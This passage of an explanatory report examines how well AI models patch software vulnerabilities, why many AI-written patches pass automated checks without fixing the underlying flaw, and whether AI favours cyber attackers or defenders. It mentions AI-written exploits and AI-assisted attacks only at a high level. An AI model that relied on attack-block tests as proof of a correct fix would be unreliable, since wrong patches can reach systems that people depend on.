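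Of 6,080 patches, 26.0% succeeded. Another 20.1% fixed the flaw but changed the program's behaviour, and 53.9% left the flaw open, introduced a new one, or both. noze's *Model-generated patches* adds that more than a third of the successful patches blocked the known attack without fixing the underlying cause. So at most about 17% of all patches fixed the cause without side effects.

The 26% is an average over conditions that the researchers chose. 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) explains that the models received information of mixed correctness, as a developer might from a hurried colleague. The security company Trail of Bits reviewed the study and found that some prompts told the models to apply the wrong fix or forbade testing, and that the models ran at their default reasoning setting instead of the highest. It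 calculated that 86% of 3,067 patches blocked the attack supplied with the test, according to Wheeler's *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI*.

The 86% and the 26% are compatible because they measure different things. A patch can block one attack while leaving another route open or breaking something else. Trail of Bits works with OpenAI on a patching project, so it isn't a neutral critic, but its objections to the prompts concern the test's design and don't depend on who makes them. In *FLAWED’s Flaws and What This Means for Industry Research*, Hussain (2026), who used to work at Trail of Bits, found further problems, including arithmetic errors and a failure to cite earlier work.

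The 26% is therefore a poor estimate of how a careful team would do with good information and permission to run tests, and it doesn't cover simple flaws. But other research supports the more general warning that wrong patches can pass automated checks. Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* describes an earlier test in which a 2025 version of Claude Code correctly patched 33 of 63 flaws. Only about 62% of the patches that passed the automated checks were correct, which implies that about 20 wrong patches passed. Team Atlanta saw steady progress in newer agents, but had to check their patches by hand for the same reason. Pogorelec's *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* (2026) also reports that benchmarks often miss patches that stop a crash without repairing the bug.

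Mierczuk and colleagues argue that, for complex flaws, reviewing an AI's patch may require as much understanding as writing a good one. If so, a company that generates 20 patches for one flaw may only give its engineers more patches to review.

### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

AI makes it easier for both sides to find flaws. Software makers have an advantage because they can search their code before releasing it and fix flaws before any attacker knows about them. They have been using this ability. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, said the Linux kernel project patched more than a thousand flaws in one month (quoted in Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Companies can also search their own systems. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes how the institute used models to look for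 mistakes in its own cloud settings.

Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argues that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports that Chismon began with a maxim from the security researcher Halvar Flake, that attackers' problems are technical and defenders' problems are political. An attacker can try a tool as soon as it exists, but once someone finds a flaw, a company has to test a patch, get approval and find a time to install it.

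Suppose a software flaw becomes public. Without AI, attackers need 30 days to build a working attack. The software vendor needs 5 days to write a patch, and the manufacturer needs another 15 to test and approve it. The manufacturer therefore installs the patch on day 20, ten days before the first attack. Suppose AI cuts the time needed to build the attack and to write the patch to one day each, while testing and approval still take 15. The manufacturer then installs the patch on day 16, after 15 days of exposure to attack, so it is worse off even though AI sped up the technical work on both sides.

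Mistakes also do more harm to defenders than to attackers. Attackers lost little by trying the AI-written exploits from October, most of which were useless, but a faulty patch to the manufacturer's payment system could stop the company from paying anyone.

The NCSC's advice after the December result reflects this concern about time. Its *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) tells organisations to reassess their risk. The agency also wants them to expose fewer systems to the internet and install patches within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). Patching within hours leaves little time for testing, which is risky if an AI wrote the patch and nobody has reviewed it carefully. Taking a system off the internet avoids that trade-off, because attackers can't reach its flaws from there.

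Events so far don't settle the argument. In September and early November, officials saw record numbers of patches but no comparable rise in attacks. By 24 November, the NCSC had observed "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, as Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. None of the exploited weaknesses were new, which suggests that attackers are currently gaining most from companies that were already slow to fix known problems.

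Attackers probably have the advantage over companies like the manufacturer, which depend on other firms' patches and can't risk installing a bad one. A cloud provider that finds flaws in its own code and updates its own servers may gain more than its attackers do. If AI is mainly uncovering a backlog of old flaws, the balance could also shift towards defenders as they fix them.

A better test would put attacking and defending agents on the same live network. Researchers have tried parts of this. In February 2025 Anthropic entered Claude in an eight-hour student contest to defend networks against human attackers. Claude came 10th of 28 teams, though the attackers targeted it less aggressively than the others. Alias Robotics' *The Unfair Advantage in Cyber Defense* reports that attackers succeeded between 0% and 55% of the time when the company's automated defender could close connections and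 change rules during the attack. Alias Robotics promotes the software it tested. A low attack success rate also doesn't show that the network stayed usable, because a defender could stop every attack by disconnecting everything.

The test should therefore also measure whether simulated employees can still do their jobs. It would need realistic security products too. Prinos and Brush (2026) built a framework to test how well agents defend against an automated attacker when they manage Microsoft Defender, a commercial product. They point out that such products now make some decisions by themselves, so the agent has to work with a system it can't fully observe.

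Researchers could run the same attacks against a defender that can isolate a computer immediately and against one that has to wait for a person's approval. Comparing the results would show how much protection a company loses by requiring approval and how many computers it avoids isolating by mistake. AISI plans to add active defences to its ranges, which would make this comparison possible on networks that leading models have already attacked.
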